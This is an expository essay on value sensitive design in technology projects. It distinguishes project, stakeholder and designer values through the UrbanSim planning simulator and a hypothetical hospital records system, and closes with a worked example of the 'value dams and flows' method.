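# Project values, stakeholder values and designer values: which a technology project should adopt as design targets

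## Value sensitive design and the question of whose values count

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology in which designers treat human values as criteria for a good system, alongside reliability, efficiency and correctness. Researchers in the United States began to develop it in the 1990s, mainly for computing, and their projects have ranged from web browsers to implantable heart devices. Designers who use this approach have to decide whose values a system should serve, because those who pay for it, those who build it and those who live with it often care about different things.

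Suppose a hospital is replacing its patient records system. The health authority that funds the work wants accountability, meaning that it can trace which member of staff read or changed any record. Patients want privacy, and some would be dismayed if a clerk in another department learned that they had seen a psychiatrist. The engineers value openness and would like to publish the source code and let outside researchers query the data. Some of these aims are compatible. A log of who opened which record satisfies the authority and also helps to catch a prying clerk. But the log also shows which patients attended which clinic, so the hospital has one more sensitive file to protect, and open queries would probably trouble patients much more than open code.

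The literature on value sensitive design distinguishes project, stakeholder and designer values. A **project value** is one that the project has openly agreed to support, and it guides the design and serves as a criterion for judging it. A **stakeholder value** is one held by some, though not necessarily all, of the people or groups a technology affects. A **designer value** is a personal or professional value that a designer brings to the work. In the hospital, accountability is something one powerful stakeholder wants, and it becomes a project value only when the project openly commits to it.

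### What counts as a value

The chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006) uses "value" to mean whatever a person or group considers important in life, rather than economic worth. Its examples include children, clean air and morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) narrows the definition slightly, by giving most attention to the moral side of what people find important. Morning tea still counts as a value under this definition, but designers should spend most of their effort on ethical and moral values.

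In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues used "moral values" to mean those that concern fairness, justice, human welfare and virtue. A liking for a particular screen colour is a personal preference, and a standard protocol is a convention. The approach covers both but gives them less emphasis. Friedman and colleagues left each project to analyse how much weight a moral value should have against a preference, and did not require that the moral value always prevail. In the hospital, staff could choose their own screen colours from a menu with little effect on anyone else. A patient's claim to privacy is harder to meet through individual choice, because other people's settings and habits can defeat it.

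Usability is also a separate matter. A usable system is easy to learn and operate, behaves consistently and lets people recover from their mistakes. The 2006 chapter borrows an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a computer system that checks claims for unemployment benefit by asking applicants many personal questions and looking for inconsistencies in the answers. Such a system might be very usable, yet some people might find it unacceptable because it intrudes on their privacy. Usability and ethical values do overlap, though. Friedman and colleagues list thirteen values with ethical import that often arise in system design, and one of them is "universal usability", which means making all people successful users of information technology. A menu that blind patients cannot operate, for example, raises a question of fairness as well as usability.

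Even a value that everyone endorses needs a working definition. A 1999 report from the US Computer Science and Telecommunications Board used "trust" for systems that perform as expected, for example by being correct, secure and reliable. Friedman, Kahn and a colleague instead treated trust as a relation between people, in which those who are vulnerable to harm from others believe that those others will not harm them. A hospital with well-tested software could meet the board's definition but fail the second by selling its patients' data.

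### Three investigations, and what features can do

Practitioners of value sensitive design combine three kinds of work. In conceptual investigations, they analyse which people a technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In empirical investigations, they study those people and their circumstances using interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. In technical investigations, they study how a technology's existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or they design new mechanisms. The results of each investigation inform the others, in no fixed order.

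An early project on web browsers shows how they affect one another. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues wanted browsers to support informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They began with concepts, drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects to arrive at five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used the criteria to assess Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer as the browsers developed from 1995 to 1999. Both had improved, but in 1999 they still accepted every cookie by default, without notifying the user. So the team modified the Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as a site set it and let the user manage it immediately.

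Early versions of the browser supported consent but were less usable. After evaluations during development, the team added a criterion, minimal distraction, reasoning that people who face constant requests will start to accept or refuse them by rote. Testing had changed the team's account of informed consent itself. A designer who treated "informed consent" as a finished specification from the start would have built a browser whose constant requests produced little real consent.

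In value sensitive design, Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's features make some values easier to realise and others harder, while actual use depends on its users' goals. A screwdriver turns screws well and can also serve as a pry bar or a weeding tool, but it makes a poor ladle. An office calendar that displays everyone's appointments in detail makes accountability easy and privacy difficult, whatever its designers intended. On this view, designers cannot guarantee a value by building for it, but nor can they be neutral. Almost any calendar will favour some arrangement between colleagues over another, so it matters whose values its designers had in mind.

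### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design divides stakeholders, the people whose values might count, into two groups. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by the system without using it. *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, a 2004 conference paper by Borning, Friedman and Kahn, gives the example of a hospital chart system, where doctors, nurses and other health workers are direct stakeholders and patients and their families are indirect ones. In the 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues observed that designers of computerised medical records had often attended to insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

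Designers can overlook indirect stakeholders without meaning to. Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues wanted to learn whether a large screen showing a live view of a public plaza could give office workers some of the benefits of a window for health, mood and creativity. Early in the conceptual work, they noticed that everyone who walked across the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it. They surveyed 750 passers-by, interviewed 30 in depth, and found a difference that a study of office workers as users would have missed. More women than men expressed concern about the invasion of privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and to one viewer or to millions.

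Direct and indirect stakeholders are defined by their roles, so one person can be both. An urban planner who runs a traffic simulation at work and lives in the region it covers is a direct stakeholder as a user and an indirect one as a resident. Designers can also turn indirect stakeholders into direct ones. Friedman, Borning and colleagues (2008), in *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy*, describe how they gave an environmental group, a county programme and an association of estate agents their own pages within a planning system, so that organisations previously outside it could interact with it directly.

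It is harder to decide where to stop counting people as stakeholders. Decisions about roads and housing change a region's greenhouse gas emissions, so, as Borning and colleagues conceded in 2004, every person on earth and every future generation could count as a stakeholder. They took the pragmatic approach of considering how strongly each group is affected and drawing a line at some point. The usual rule of thumb gives priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups who are moderately affected. In the 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues add that designers should give reasons for the groups they include, and that the reasons for leaving others out can matter just as much. Giving these reasons lets others challenge where the line is drawn, but drawing it still requires judgement.

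### From two sources of value to three

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the approach to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Kahn on human agency and responsible computing. The name first appeared in a 1996 article by Friedman. The US National Science Foundation funded workshops on the approach in 1999 and 2000, and in 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a laboratory for it at the University of Washington.

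The separation of value sources came out of one of that group's projects, UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow over twenty years or more. Planners and officials use it to compare the long-term effects of choices such as a new rail line or a new freeway. The UrbanSim team could not concentrate on one value, as the browser team had with informed consent, because the people with a stake in land use wanted different things. These included walkable neighbourhoods, room for business to expand, protection of property rights, affordable housing, short commutes and as little government as possible, and many of these aims conflicted. A simulation built around any one of them would have lost the confidence of everybody else.

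As "a key initial move", Borning and colleagues therefore separated explicitly supported values, which they wanted to embed in the simulation, from stakeholder values, which were important to some stakeholders but not necessarily to all. They committed the software to fairness, accountability and democracy, and left stakeholders to argue over the other values with the simulation's help. The 2006 chapter, already in preparation when the conference paper appeared, contains the same distinction.

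In the 2004 wording, the explicitly supported values are those "we explicitly want to embed", where "we" are the people writing the software. With only two categories, the scheme has no place for values the designers held but decided to keep out. The 2017 survey credits the third category, designer values, to *Informing public deliberation* (Borning, Friedman and colleagues, 2005), a paper on UrbanSim's indicators, the variables that report simulation results on matters people care about, such as population density. According to the survey, the designers' own sympathies leaned towards the environment, while the project had committed itself to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly.

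The new category raised the question of whether designers should set their own perspectives aside and respond entirely to users. Friedman and Borning put this question to their students in a 2009 University of Washington course handout, *Designers’ Values; Organizational and Public Participation*, and added, "is this even possible?" They assigned the 2005 paper as one approach to the problem and an article on game design as another. The name "value source analysis" appears in the 2017 survey, as the second of fourteen methods. The laboratory's web page, *About VSD*, now lists the three-way distinction as one of the approach's theoretical constructs.

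### Value source analysis

In value source analysis, a team lists project, stakeholder and designer values separately and compares the lists. Friedman and colleagues advise teams to start with the project values, which typically come from principled analysis and public negotiation, or from the terms of the funding. The designers then describe their own backgrounds and perspectives. For the stakeholder list, the team identifies the stakeholder groups, lists the likely benefits and harms for each, and infers from these which values are at stake. That inference is sometimes trivial, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy. It is harder for companionship from a robot, which may involve psychological welfare, accountability and identity. The team can then use interviews and similar studies to find values it had not thought of.

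For the imaginary hospital, the project's list would include accountability, the patients' list privacy, and the engineers' list openness. The doctors might add professional autonomy and dislike the access log for that reason. By comparing the lists, the team can see that it has promised nothing yet on privacy, although the patients have a great deal to lose. It can also notice the engineers' plan for open data queries before the plan enters the specification as ordinary good practice. Friedman and colleagues think teams can use the exercise to remind themselves that a project need not support every relevant value its designers hold. They suggest that a team may need further methods to manage serious differences between the designers' values and the project's.

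The evidence for value source analysis is narrow. The survey favours techniques that several projects had used and refined, yet it cites only one foundational study for this method, UrbanSim, which came from the same research group. It cites four for the analysis of direct and indirect stakeholders. UrbanSim is a persuasive case but an unusually favourable one, because it was a publicly funded university project with government agencies as its first users, and stakeholders could argue out their disagreements in a political process outside the software. A commercial records system has fewer of these advantages.

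The lists also do not show which values should take priority. If nine in ten patients told the hospital that they cared about privacy, the team would learn something important about patients, but, as the 2006 chapter points out, such facts do not by themselves entail what anyone ought to do. The health authority's funding does not settle the question either. Someone still has to decide which values the project should commit to, and what it owes to the values it leaves out and to the people who hold them.

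## Project values: what it means to adopt a value as a design target

In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues define project values as an "agreed upon set of values to guide system development throughout the design process". They add that these values can also serve as evaluation criteria, and that projects typically arrive at them through principled analysis, public negotiation or the terms of their funding. Agreement and guidance are essential to this definition. The words "can" and "typically" make the rest look optional, but it would be odd to call a value a design target if nobody could use it to criticise the finished system.

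### What the definition requires

A project's commitments differ from one person's hopes because people have agreed to them. An engineer at the imaginary hospital might decide alone to protect patients' privacy and write careful code for a year. If a colleague then undid that work to save time, the colleague would not be breaking a commitment, because the project had never made one. Friedman and colleagues do not specify who has to agree. For UrbanSim, the urban growth simulator, the research team did. Borning and colleagues announced the project's commitments in 2004, when interviews with a representative set of stakeholder groups were still only planned.

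That history helps clarify an ambiguous phrase in the survey, "principled analysis negotiated through public processes". It could mean that the public has to debate the analysis, or that analysis and negotiation are two separate routes to a project value. Even UrbanSim would hardly qualify on the first reading. So public negotiation is best understood as a common origin of project values rather than part of their definition.

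A grant can also explain why a project has a value, but the team may still need to protect its other values from the grant's influence. In 2008 Friedman and colleagues grouped funding with ease of implementation, data availability and legal requirements as "pragmatics", and wanted a procedure to stop such considerations from unduly influencing what they built next.

It is less obvious that the agreement has to be explicit. Participatory design, a Scandinavian tradition from the 1970s and 1980s in which workers help to design the systems they will use, developed under supportive labour laws and in a fairly homogeneous culture. Borning and colleagues suggest that designers there might take values such as participation for granted, without discussing them much. People elsewhere who adopted the tradition kept techniques such as rough prototypes but often dropped the commitment to workplace democracy.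 An unspoken agreement can work well among people who already share it, but it is easily lost when new people take up the work.

Openness also helps those with little power. The 2017 survey gives the example of assembly-line workers, who may have almost no control over the design or use of a system that affects them. Friedman and colleagues think that explicit project values can help legitimize including such people's perspectives. A worker who objects to a monitoring feature can then cite something the project has already promised, which is safer than appearing to complain on her own behalf.

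To guide the whole process, a value must be able to change decisions from the start. A company that discovers after launch that its product saves paper can advertise the fact, but sustainability did not guide the design. Sustainability also did not guide the design if no result could have counted as a failure. Being usable as a criterion therefore seems to mean more than the survey's "can" suggests, even if a team never does a formal evaluation.

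### Goals, laws, requirements and accidents

An organisation can name a value in its mission statement without committing anyone to a design decision. The Washington Association of Realtors, the estate agents' group that contributed pages to UrbanSim, promotes a strong economy, plenty of housing opportunities, good schools and parks, safe neighbourhoods and great transportation choices. Friedman and colleagues distinguish these general principles from the association's specific policy recommendations. Few people would object to the principles, and the backers of almost any city plan could claim to honour them. A software team that adopted "housing opportunities" as a project value would have to decide whether it meant more homes, cheaper homes or homes for people who have none, and then accept that its software might fail by that definition.

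A functional goal describes what a system should do. UrbanSim has to forecast how a region will develop, and the team tested this by starting the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and running it to 1994. According to Friedman and colleagues in the 2006 chapter, the predicted and actual patterns of employment had a correlation of 0.917, allowing for displacement by one map cell. A simulator with secret code could have met this functional goal just as well, but residents would have had no way to check how it reached its results.

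Goals and values can still overlap. UrbanSim's primary purpose was to help planners and others make better-informed decisions, but it had a secondary goal of making the planning process more democratic, which is very close to one of its project values. The two differ mostly in how the team uses them. The goal is an effect the team hopes to have on planning, while the project value is a reason to reject some ways of building the software even if they would improve the forecasts.

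Legal constraints bind a team whether or not it agrees with them. Friedman and colleagues mention wheelchair access as an issue that deserves priority on moral grounds, even though it may affect only a minority of stakeholders. Suppose a law required every transport plan to report on wheelchair access. A team that merely obeyed the law could stop if the legislature repealed it, while a team committed to fairness would have a reason to continue, and perhaps to ask about blind passengers, whom the law did not cover. Both teams might begin with the same feature, so an outsider could not always tell from the software whether a team valued fairness or was only complying with the law.

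Design requirements are more specific than values and easier to replace. UrbanSim's team wanted to avoid favouring one mode of transport over another, so it had to be able to simulate walking. That required a finer map than a model of car traffic needs, since a walk to the shops may begin and end within one large zone. Fairness is the value, and the finer map is a requirement that follows from it. If somebody found a good way to estimate walking trips from a coarse map, the team could drop the requirement without weakening its commitment to fairness.

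Technologies also favour values that nobody chose. Route Fifty (2003), a publication for state and local government, reported a conference talk by Borning and Paul Waddell, the co-directors of the centre that developed UrbanSim. Waddell said existing transportation models were too coarse geographically to predict accurately, for example, how a housing development would affect driving and walking. Even if the builders of those models had nothing against pedestrians, a council that relied on the models would have learned more about traffic than about walking, which would have given car travel an advantage in the debate.

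In other systems, designers settle such matters on purpose. Friedman and colleagues describe a notification service for office groups whose designer, Fuchs, chose to let one person's wish for privacy override other people's wish to know who was around and what they were doing. The laboratory's web page, *About VSD*, speaks of "values explicitly supported by the technology", where "explicitly" is needed to exclude the accidental cases. The phrase is also a little misleading, because a project can adopt a value and then build a technology that fails to support it.

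### UrbanSim's three commitments

Planners give UrbanSim a scenario, meaning a package of possible policies and investments, and it simulates how households, businesses and property developers might respond year by year. It then reports the resulting patterns of building, travel, resource use and environmental impact. In *Citizen Access to Simulations*, Borning contrasts such simulations with the game SimCity, in which a player can decree that a district will change. Users of a planning simulation should have only the powers that real citizens and governments have, such as changing the zoning or building a light railway, and must then wait to see whether the simulated residents move in.

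UrbanSim's first users were metropolitan planning organisations, which US federal law makes responsible for regional transport and land use planning. Their forecasts can affect where a freeway goes or which fields become suburbs. The law left the UrbanSim team to decide how its software should treat people who disagree about the plan, and the team committed to three values.

Borning and colleagues used **fairness**, the first of these values, to mean that the simulation should be free of bias. It should not treat any group of stakeholders unfairly or favour any policy or mode of transport. In 2008 Friedman and colleagues described bias as discrimination that is systematic and unfair. A single wrong figure for one street is therefore not bias, because it is not systematic. Nor is a map that correctly shows one district as more expensive than another, because it is not unfair. Friedman and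 colleagues also distinguished actual from perceived bias and expected new biases to emerge over time. Fairness therefore committed the team to checking the system before release and providing a way to correct it later.

The second commitment was **accountability**. As far as possible, stakeholders should be able to confirm that the simulation reflects their values, judge its validity and develop an appropriate level of confidence in its results. Someone who inspects the model and decides to trust it less has therefore also benefited from accountability. The team published its source code, among other measures, and UrbanSim's later documentation still describes its method as transparent. But publishing the code did not achieve much by itself. *The UrbanSim Project*, a set of slides by Borning, lists professional modellers' unwillingness to read the code among the problems of the first three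 versions. After the team rewrote it in another programming language, "a few technically savvy modelers" were willing to read it. Ordinary residents would presumably have needed much more help.

Under the third commitment, **democracy**, the simulation should support the democratic process in planning. The team concluded that the model should not favour or rule out any set of stakeholder values in advance. It should let people say what matters most to them and compare the scenarios on that basis. The commitment also affected the order of work, since the team had a reason to make the system able to answer questions about any issue that mattered to a significant number of stakeholders. However, Friedman and colleagues did not want to set priorities by a simple majority vote, so wheelchair access could move up the list.

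Borning and colleagues list environmental sustainability and property rights as stakeholder values. Neither is among the three commitments, because the rule against favouring any set of values in advance excludes both. Suppose a region proposes an urban growth boundary, a line beyond which it restricts building. An environmentalist may welcome the boundary because it saves farmland, but a farmer just outside it may lose the chance to sell her land for housing. If the project had adopted sustainability, the farmer could reasonably suspect that the software was biased against her from the start, and the environmentalist could suspect the same if it had adopted property rights.

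The two values still mattered to the designers' work even though the team had left them off its list. The team had to build a system that let the environmentalist find out how much farmland each scenario would consume and let the farmer see what would happen to land prices, whether or not they liked the answers.

### Are values about procedure neutral?

UrbanSim's project values concern procedure, meaning how the system treats people and their other values while they make a decision. Sustainability, short commutes and affordable housing concern outcomes, meaning what the region should be like afterwards. A rough test for a procedural value is whether one could check that the project had kept its commitment without knowing which plan the region chose. One could check accountability this way by examining the code and its documentation, whereas checking affordable housing would require looking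 at rents.

Whether a value is a project value or a stakeholder value depends on what it applies to, and its name can be misleading. Fairness is one of UrbanSim's project values, but the team lists "environmental justice", which is a kind of fairness, as a stakeholder value. The project committed to making the simulation fair and left stakeholders to debate whether a fair city would put its next waste plant in a rich district or a poor one.

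Borning and colleagues thought nobody would seriously dispute their commitments. They wrote that it would probably be hard to find anyone who wanted an unfair simulation, less accountability or a weaker democratic process, and that nobody had challenged the commitments so far. This is plausible up to a point. People who disagree about a freeway can both want an honest forecast of its effects, so procedural values appeal to many more people than most outcome values do.

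Still, procedural values are not neutral between all stakeholders. The team's own list of stakeholder values includes minimal government intervention. Someone who holds this value strongly may think that a region should have no land use plan, however democratic, and may regard better planning software as a step in the wrong direction. The project can give this person accurate results about a scenario with very little regulation, but it cannot be neutral about whether public planning is a good idea, because its purpose is to support it.

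People can also agree on fairness in general but disagree about what it requires. The team organised the things people value in cities under economic, environmental and social headings, and acknowledged in 2008 that these categories did not capture every stakeholder's worldview. The model could not simulate some things people care about, such as the quality of a city's theatre and music. The team aimed for rough parity between categories and gave extra weight to morally important issues. Both choices seem sensible, but the second required somebody to decide which issues were moral, and a different team might have decided differently.

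Technical limits can bias a system even when its designers are trying to be fair. At one stage UrbanSim offered 23 indicators on land use and property development but none on environmental impact, because those needed closer integration with another organisation's travel model. A property developer could have learned more from it at that point than a campaigner against air pollution. The team's commitment to fairness later led it to add four environmental indicators, but until then that commitment would not have helped the campaigner at a public meeting.

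By 2008 Friedman and colleagues explicitly denied that any presentation is entirely neutral. They compared their approach to Washington State's voters' pamphlet, which prints an official title and factual description of each proposed law alongside arguments for and against it. People often go to court over the titles. The team therefore claimed only that it is useful to separate material that mainly describes from material that mainly advocates. *The minority report*, an independent paper on urban indicators in general, goes somewhat further. It argues that indicators give nobody an objective view from above, though it allows that most people can change their perspective when they have better information. Users were also divided. In a study of twenty Seattle residents, 55% judged that the complete system did not discriminate unfairly, with unsure answers counted against the system.

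Borning and colleagues also relied on a legitimate and democratic political process to settle disputes about outcomes, and said that UrbanSim could not repair a fundamentally flawed one. If a council held its hearings when shift workers could not attend, an even-handed simulation would mostly serve the people who could. "Even-handed" describes UrbanSim's aim better than "neutral", because the project promised to treat a wide range of outcome values alike within a process of public planning. Critics can hold the project to that promise without expecting it to have no values of its own.

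### Projects with a partisan purpose

UrbanSim's designers avoided outcome values because public bodies would use it to make decisions for everyone in a region. The definition of a project value does not impose this restraint on all projects. It requires agreement on a value to guide the work, but does not require everyone the work affects to share that value. Borning lists advocacy groups and business associations, as well as governments, among the possible users of public simulations.

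An environmental campaign may adopt a contested value if it does so openly. For example, a group that opposes a bypass might build an online map of the farmland the road would destroy. The group can make conservation a project value, put the farmland in the foreground and leave its opponents to publish their own map of the journeys the road would shorten. Readers who know who made the map, and why, can allow for its emphasis. The group's commitment to conservation justifies focusing on farmland, but it does not excuse exaggerating the number of acres or concealing how the group calculated them. A false figure would deceive supporters and opponents alike.

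UrbanSim's team had to make room for this sort of advocacy in a system that was meant to be fair, a difficulty Borning and colleagues had identified in 2005. The team kept the outside organisations' pages separate from the technical documentation, which they reserved for description. Friedman and colleagues thought it was valuable for stakeholders to see one environmental group's case against urban sprawl, but that it would have been out of place in the documentation. The county government's pages favoured a similar direction of growth, but had a different standing because they presented adopted public policy.

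Openness works less well once people cannot avoid the tool. If the regional planning body adopted the campaign's map as its official means of assessing roads, a commuter who cared more about journey times would be subject to a value she had never accepted, and a notice about the map's origins would not help her much. The planning body would need to add the effects that the campaign had left out, or defend conservation as a public commitment. Some values remain objectionable even in a private campaign that declares its purpose openly. A group that wanted to keep an ethnic minority out of a neighbourhood could state its aim openly and build a tool that served it well. Exclusion would then be a project value, because the definition covers any value a project has adopted, whether or not it should have.

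## Stakeholder values: recording them, serving them and settling conflicts

A planning body that wants to correct a one-sided map must first find out what the map's critics care about. It can guess some of their values, since most commuters dislike long journeys and most patients dislike gossip about their illnesses. But people also hold values that designers would not guess, or mean something unexpected by a familiar word, so practitioners of value sensitive design have developed several ways of asking people what they value.

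### How designers find out what people value

In a typical interview, the researcher asks whether it is all right or not all right for a technology to have a certain feature, and then asks why. Suppose the engineers at the imaginary hospital ask two patients whether receptionists should see which clinics they have attended, and both say no. The first has a receptionist for a neighbour and is afraid she will talk. The second once missed an operation because a receptionist misread his record. A stricter confidentiality rule might reassure the first patient, but it would not prevent misread records.

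In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues describe ways to sharpen such questions. An interviewer can describe two people who prefer different designs for different reasons, and ask the participant whose view is closer to their own. Researchers can also vary one detail at a time. Munson and colleagues, who studied public records online, asked how comfortable people would be with searches by state, city, zip code and so on, down to a person's full name. Somebody may accept a search by city but object to a search by surname. Researchers who asked only a single question about "public records" would not learn where that person's view changed.

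Researchers then sort the answers by the kind of reason people gave. For the study of passers-by whose images appeared on an office screen, they wrote a 36-page manual that defined each kind and gave sample answers. One person thought the university might have a right to film the plaza because it owned it, while another felt a property right in their own image. Both reasons concerned property, but a designer who knew only that would have missed that one favoured the university and the other the person being filmed.

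Drawings can bring out beliefs that people find hard to put into words. When Friedman and her colleagues asked web users to draw a secure connection, one drew information travelling in code, and another drew a box around a particular place on the web. Users rely on such beliefs when they decide what to type into a website. Physical models help in a similar way when a technology does not exist yet. Denning and colleagues showed heart patients mock-ups of ways to protect an implanted device from tampering, including a bracelet printed with a password and a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the models crude to suggest that the designs could still change.

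Designers also write stories, called value scenarios, about what might happen once a technology is in wide use. Czeskis and colleagues wrote one about Paul, a father who secretly installs a tracking app on his son Ben's phone after a colleague tells him that parents who do not are negligent. Paul finds nothing wrong, but he learns things about Ben's best friend that the friend's own parents probably do not know. When Ben discovers the app, he throws the phone away and stops talking. Czeskis and colleagues wrote the story before interviewing any families, and it helped them identify the friend as an indirect stakeholder, whom they could easily have missed if they had thought only about parents and their own children.

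Some values emerge only over months. Nathan studied two ecovillages, communities organised around sustainable living, and found that email sometimes conflicted with a commitment to equal access to information, because some members had little money or little experience with computers. Just asking the villagers whether they liked email might not have revealed this. Friedman and Hendry advise designers to use several methods and to keep asking throughout a project.

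### The objection to a ready-made list

Designers who already have a list of important values may listen mainly for those. In *Values as Lived Experience* (2009), Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued that published classifications of values steered researchers towards some concerns and away from others, and that designers should study people's own expressions of value earlier in the process. They illustrated this approach with three case studies from their own fieldwork, which used photographs to start interviews. Someone who brings a picture of their own kitchen or street helps choose the subject of the interview, instead of only answering a researcher's question about privacy.

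Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people to write stories about how a mobile phone could help keep a homeless person safe, and the responses show some of what a list can miss. Friedman and Hendry report that one young man wanted to use his phone to record police officers who harassed him. Another thought phones did not keep people safe, because after calling the police "you might get beat up later for snitching". A young woman found even a phone that did not work useful for hitchhiking, since a "weirdo" was less likely to pick up someone who seemed to be on a call. An engineer starting from "safety" might instead have proposed a button that called the police.

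These stories support the objection, but the objection also applies to the study itself, because Woelfer and colleagues chose safety as the subject. The young people could redefine safety but could not easily say they cared more about something else.

Friedman and colleagues concede that any list of values is incomplete, and that designers can misuse one to give the listed values authority over others that may matter just as much. They still think a list can quickly point a team to important issues and help justify the work in organisations that do not usually consider values. On this view, a list is a prompt that interviews and fieldwork should supplement. The work with homeless young people offers some support for this, because Friedman and Hendry name caring, self-worth and relationship building among its key values, and none of these is among the thirteen on the 2006 list.

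The two sides still differ over what to do first. Friedman and colleagues usually recommend starting with an analysis on paper, then checking it against what people say. That order helps designers identify people they might not have thought to interview, such as the passers-by in the plaza, while starting with fieldwork helps them identify values they might not have thought to ask about. A team could first work out on paper who is affected, then ask some open questions before listing the values. The demand for more fieldwork has had a lasting influence. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024), a study of how patients decide whether to share their data, links that demand to calls for participants to have a stronger voice in design.

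Better interviews cannot settle whether a project should adopt the values they reveal. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) discusses criticism by the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, who doubts that such interviews can even separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims".

### Serving a value without endorsing it

A project can help people pursue a value without adopting it as a standard for its own work. A public library does this when it stocks the manifestos of rival parties. UrbanSim's team tried something similar with its indicators. Different people wanted different indicators and wanted to explain why theirs mattered.

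The team began with three organisations: Northwest Environment Watch, the King County Benchmark Program and the Washington Association of Realtors. It wanted a range of political and economic views, Friedman and colleagues explained in 2008, and it favoured organisations that had already published their concerns, because their pages would be easier to prepare. Each agreed to present its own views and did not have to agree with the others or with UrbanSim's designers. All three asked the team to write a first draft from their published material, so the designers were writing advocacy for positions that some of them may not have shared. One organisation then edited its own pages, and the other two sent comments through several rounds of changes.

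Northwest Environment Watch used its pages to argue against sprawl, which it blamed for oil consumption, greenhouse gas emissions and the loss of farmland. It chose a map of population density to show which neighbourhoods were compact and which were spread out, and the fraction of people living in compact neighbourhoods to give a single figure for the whole region.

King County already tracked local trends to see whether its policies were working, and wanted to use simulation to project those trends into the future. Its pages listed land use, economics, affordable housing, transportation and the environment, but at the time UrbanSim had suitable indicators only for land use. For each of these indicators, the county stated the outcome its adopted policies called for.

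The realtors concentrated on housing, arguing that a community needs to set aside enough land for new homes. They linked to figures for population, the number of households and the acres of vacant land suitable for development. An environmentalist could also use the vacant land figure to measure the countryside still at risk. UrbanSim could calculate it for both without implying that the land should or shouldn't be developed.

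Each organisation had more control over its own pages than it would have had in an equal partnership with the designers, but less over UrbanSim itself, where it could recommend new indicators but not require them. This division seems sensible, because if the realtors could have vetoed a figure on farmland, UrbanSim would have served their values at the environmentalists' expense.

The team still needed a way to choose among the recommendations, since a new indicator could require changes to the simulation itself. It weighed three considerations:

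- **Coverage.** If a major category, such as the environment, had no indicators, the team had a reason to do more work there. It did not insist on equal numbers, because one good indicator can be worth more than four loosely relevant ones.
- **Partners' requests.** The designers could tell a partner that an indicator would be hard to build, but not that it was unimportant. Widespread public concern also counted, as did a minority's moral claims, such as wheelchair access.
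- **Practicality.** The team considered cost, available data and the difficulty of the work, but did not want them to dominate.

The process led to 13 new indicators, 24% of the 54 that UrbanSim then offered.

| Category | Before | Added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Environmental impacts | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Households and population | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Land use and property development | 23 | 0 | 23 |
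| Transportation | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The new indicators included greenhouse gas emissions, petrol consumption per person and the share of trips by public transport. A separate travel model had already produced some transport figures, but people could not get them through UrbanSim's indicator pages. The environmental group and the county had both asked for environmental and transport indicators, and these categories also had the largest gaps. The new indicators were therefore easy to defend, but they were also an easy test of the rule. Friedman and colleagues do not describe a case in which a popular request competed with a minority's moral claim, and the rule gives no exact weights for deciding such a case.

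### When one person's value costs another

UrbanSim could serve rival values because adding an indicator takes little away from the others. Many other designs have less room for rival values. A hospital, for example, cannot both show a patient's psychiatric history to every doctor and hide it from some of them. Designers call this a value tension. It can arise between groups or within one person, such as the father in the tracking story, who wants his son to be safe and also wants him to grow up.

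In a 2007 study, Miller, Friedman and their colleagues worked with a large software company on groupware, or collaboration software, that let employees share code and answer each other's questions. As Friedman and colleagues summarise it, the design had to balance reputation, privacy and awareness of what others were doing. For example, an employee who asks a basic question in public may worry about looking incompetent, while one who writes a helpful answer may want the credit. According to *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), a study of recommender systems, the groupware work showed how stakeholders could hold conflicting views even on similar values.

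The researchers worked on the software and the company's rules together. They considered features such as anonymous posts and feedback on how often people used a contribution, as well as management policies, including whether contributions should count in annual performance reviews. The features and policies affected each other. Anonymity protects someone who is embarrassed to ask a question, but it also makes it hard for a manager to reward an answer. If reviews did count contributions, employees might also have felt pressure to post under their own names, even if the software allowed anonymous posts.

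Miller and colleagues chose among the features and policies using a method called **value dams and flows**. The designers first remove every option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects to. These objections are called value dams. From the remaining options, the designers then favour those that many people like, which are called value flows. Friedman and colleagues report that past studies set the threshold for a dam at around 7 to 10% of stakeholders, and they say how to choose a suitable figure is still an open research question.

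Researchers have since used dams and flows to rule out heart-implant security measures that patients found objectionable, and to decide when a phone app should not collect data about teenagers for their parents. The method suits such cases because a strong objection often matters more than a mild preference. If most patients slightly prefer one security measure but a few could not bear it, a majority vote would ignore how much more strongly those few feel.

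A small change in the threshold can alter the result. Suppose, for example, that the hospital asks 200 patients about four ways of checking who has opened their records.

| Design | Strongly object | Like it |
|---|---|---|
| A text message each time someone opens the record | 16 (8%) | 148 (74%) |
| A log that patients can read online | 6 (3%) | 104 (52%) |
| A printed log in the post every year | 24 (12%) | 90 (45%) |
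| No notice, but an auditor reads the log | 10 (5%) | 40 (20%) |

With a threshold of 10%, the hospital drops the printed log and chooses text messages, the most popular of the remaining designs. With a threshold of 7%, it also drops text messages and chooses the online log. The patients' answers are the same in both cases, and both thresholds fall within the range that past projects have used.

The survey is also too small to settle the matter. If the 200 patients were a random sample, the share of all patients who strongly object to text messages could plausibly be from about 5% to 13%. In an interview study with 12 patients, one person would make up just over 8%, so any participant could veto alone under a 7% threshold but not under a 10% one. A team should therefore choose its threshold before it sees the answers, and check whether a slightly different one would change the decision.

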